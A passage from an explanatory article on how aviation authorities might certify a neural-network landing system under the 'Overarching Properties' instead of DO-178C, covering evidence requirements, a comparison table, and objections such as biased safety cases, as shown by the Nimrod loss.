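or 30 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Not every such pair would agree closely enough to win a vote, which helps, but shared causes such as darkness would make matters much worse. Paul and colleagues give no failure rate for their network. How to quantify one, as engineers do for ordinary sensors, is among their open questions, together with how to define an abnormal picture for the filter and how to test whether data are representative. Until someone answers the first question, a safety engineer has nothing to put in the fault tree.

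The requirement also does not specify what the aircraft should do after the announcement. The announcement alone does not recover the aircraft, and the team considers a version of the system in which no human can take over.

Paul and colleagues describe the three channels as a simple illustration, and put the quality of the training-data requirement outside their scope. An applicant could specify better channels, for instance by comparing the cameras with a radio beam along the centreline. The example shows how easily a valid argument can rest on an inadequate requirement. For Innocuity, the team needs to show only that the downstream requirements exist and would be sufficient. Other engineers verify separately that the flight management system meets them, so they could confirm that it counts to ten correctly without checking whether that is enough.

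The same division of work applies to the step that shrinks each picture, which glare could easily disrupt. The network's argument does not cover verification of that step, and the final tests would reveal the weakness only if their data included glare.

### What changes for the applicant

The team intends the Overarching Properties to apply only to the network, while existing standards would still be used for the rest of the aircraft where they work. For the network, the applicant's task would change considerably.

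| | DO-178C | Overarching Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | A committee has already set them | The applicant proposes and justifies them |
| Subject of negotiation | How to meet the objectives | The objectives and how to meet them |
| Link from requirements to product | Trace requirements down to the code and back | Show that the product meets its requirements and that the rest of it is harmless |
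| Test coverage | Measure which code the tests ran | Justify why the test data represent the operating conditions |
| Wrong answer without a bug | Covered if it violates a requirement | Treated as a failure condition that needs mitigation |
| Final submission | Records showing that each objective is met | An argument with evidence for every premise |

In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway describe this as a shift from ticking boxes to arguing for safety. Under Holloway's constraints, the applicant still has to define a process and follow it, control every version of every document, and match the strength of the evidence to the DAL. Holloway also warns that leaving the evidence until the end will probably delay completion. A cautious company could start by proposing DO-178C as its process for showing that a system has the properties. That would work for the visual odometer,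 but for a neural network it would bring back the original problem.

### Objections to approval by argument

The people who write the argument want the product approved, so they may collect the evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case, a similar written argument, had assumed the plane was safe anyway and missed key dangers.

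Daw and Holloway answer that reviewers should look for defeaters, meaning gaps, weaknesses and counterarguments. Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, included defeaters in their arguments for three machine-learning systems. Paul and colleagues keep the final test data away from the developers, which prevents one kind of bias but doesn't help if a team never thought of testing in glare. An authority could go further and require the applicant to pay an independent team to write the case against approval.

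The battery monitor is some evidence that an argument can produce an unwelcome result. Daw and Holloway report that its developers could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative. Paul and colleagues write that the same project demonstrated the viability of their approach, with arguments that "sufficiently considered all safety risks". Both statements may be true, but an authority that read only the second would get a more favorable impression, even though it came from researchers with no product to sell.

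Two authorities, or two reviewers in one office, could also reach different verdicts on the same argument. Holloway acknowledges that the standard ways of evaluating arguments are not foolproof and take training and experience. Wasson and Holloway see an argument as a basis for negotiation until the parties share a belief, so the outcome depends partly on who negotiates. Späth and colleagues reply that written arguments let an authority compare different applicants' methods and identify the best ones. That should help eventually, but the authority will have nobody to compare the first applicant with. Comparing methods would not settle differences in policy either. EASA's initial policy would still exclude a network at DAL A even if the FAA accepted an argument for it.

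Finally, an applicant needs to know when to stop gathering evidence. DO-178C has 71 objectives at DAL A, and a company can estimate the cost of meeting them. An argument has no such limit, because a reviewer can always ask for more evidence to support what the applicant has already provided. Agogino and colleagues left the question of how much evidence is enough to a later revision of their report.

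Paul and colleagues propose that the applicant and the authority agree at the start on a plan as detailed as those DO-178C already requires. This seems the best available answer, and it would make the cost fairly predictable, but it can't guarantee that the agreed work will be enough. Holloway points out that nobody has proved the existing standards sufficient either, and that people trust them because of their long record. But that record comes from software whose behaviour engineers could specify, and the Overarching Properties have no comparable record.

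Another FAA publication, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), favours a more familiar solution: new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The two approaches may conflict less than they seem to, since Daw and Holloway intend the properties mainly for technologies that have no agreed method yet. If several applicants win approval with similar arguments, a committee could turn the common parts into a standard, which would give later applicants a checklist again.
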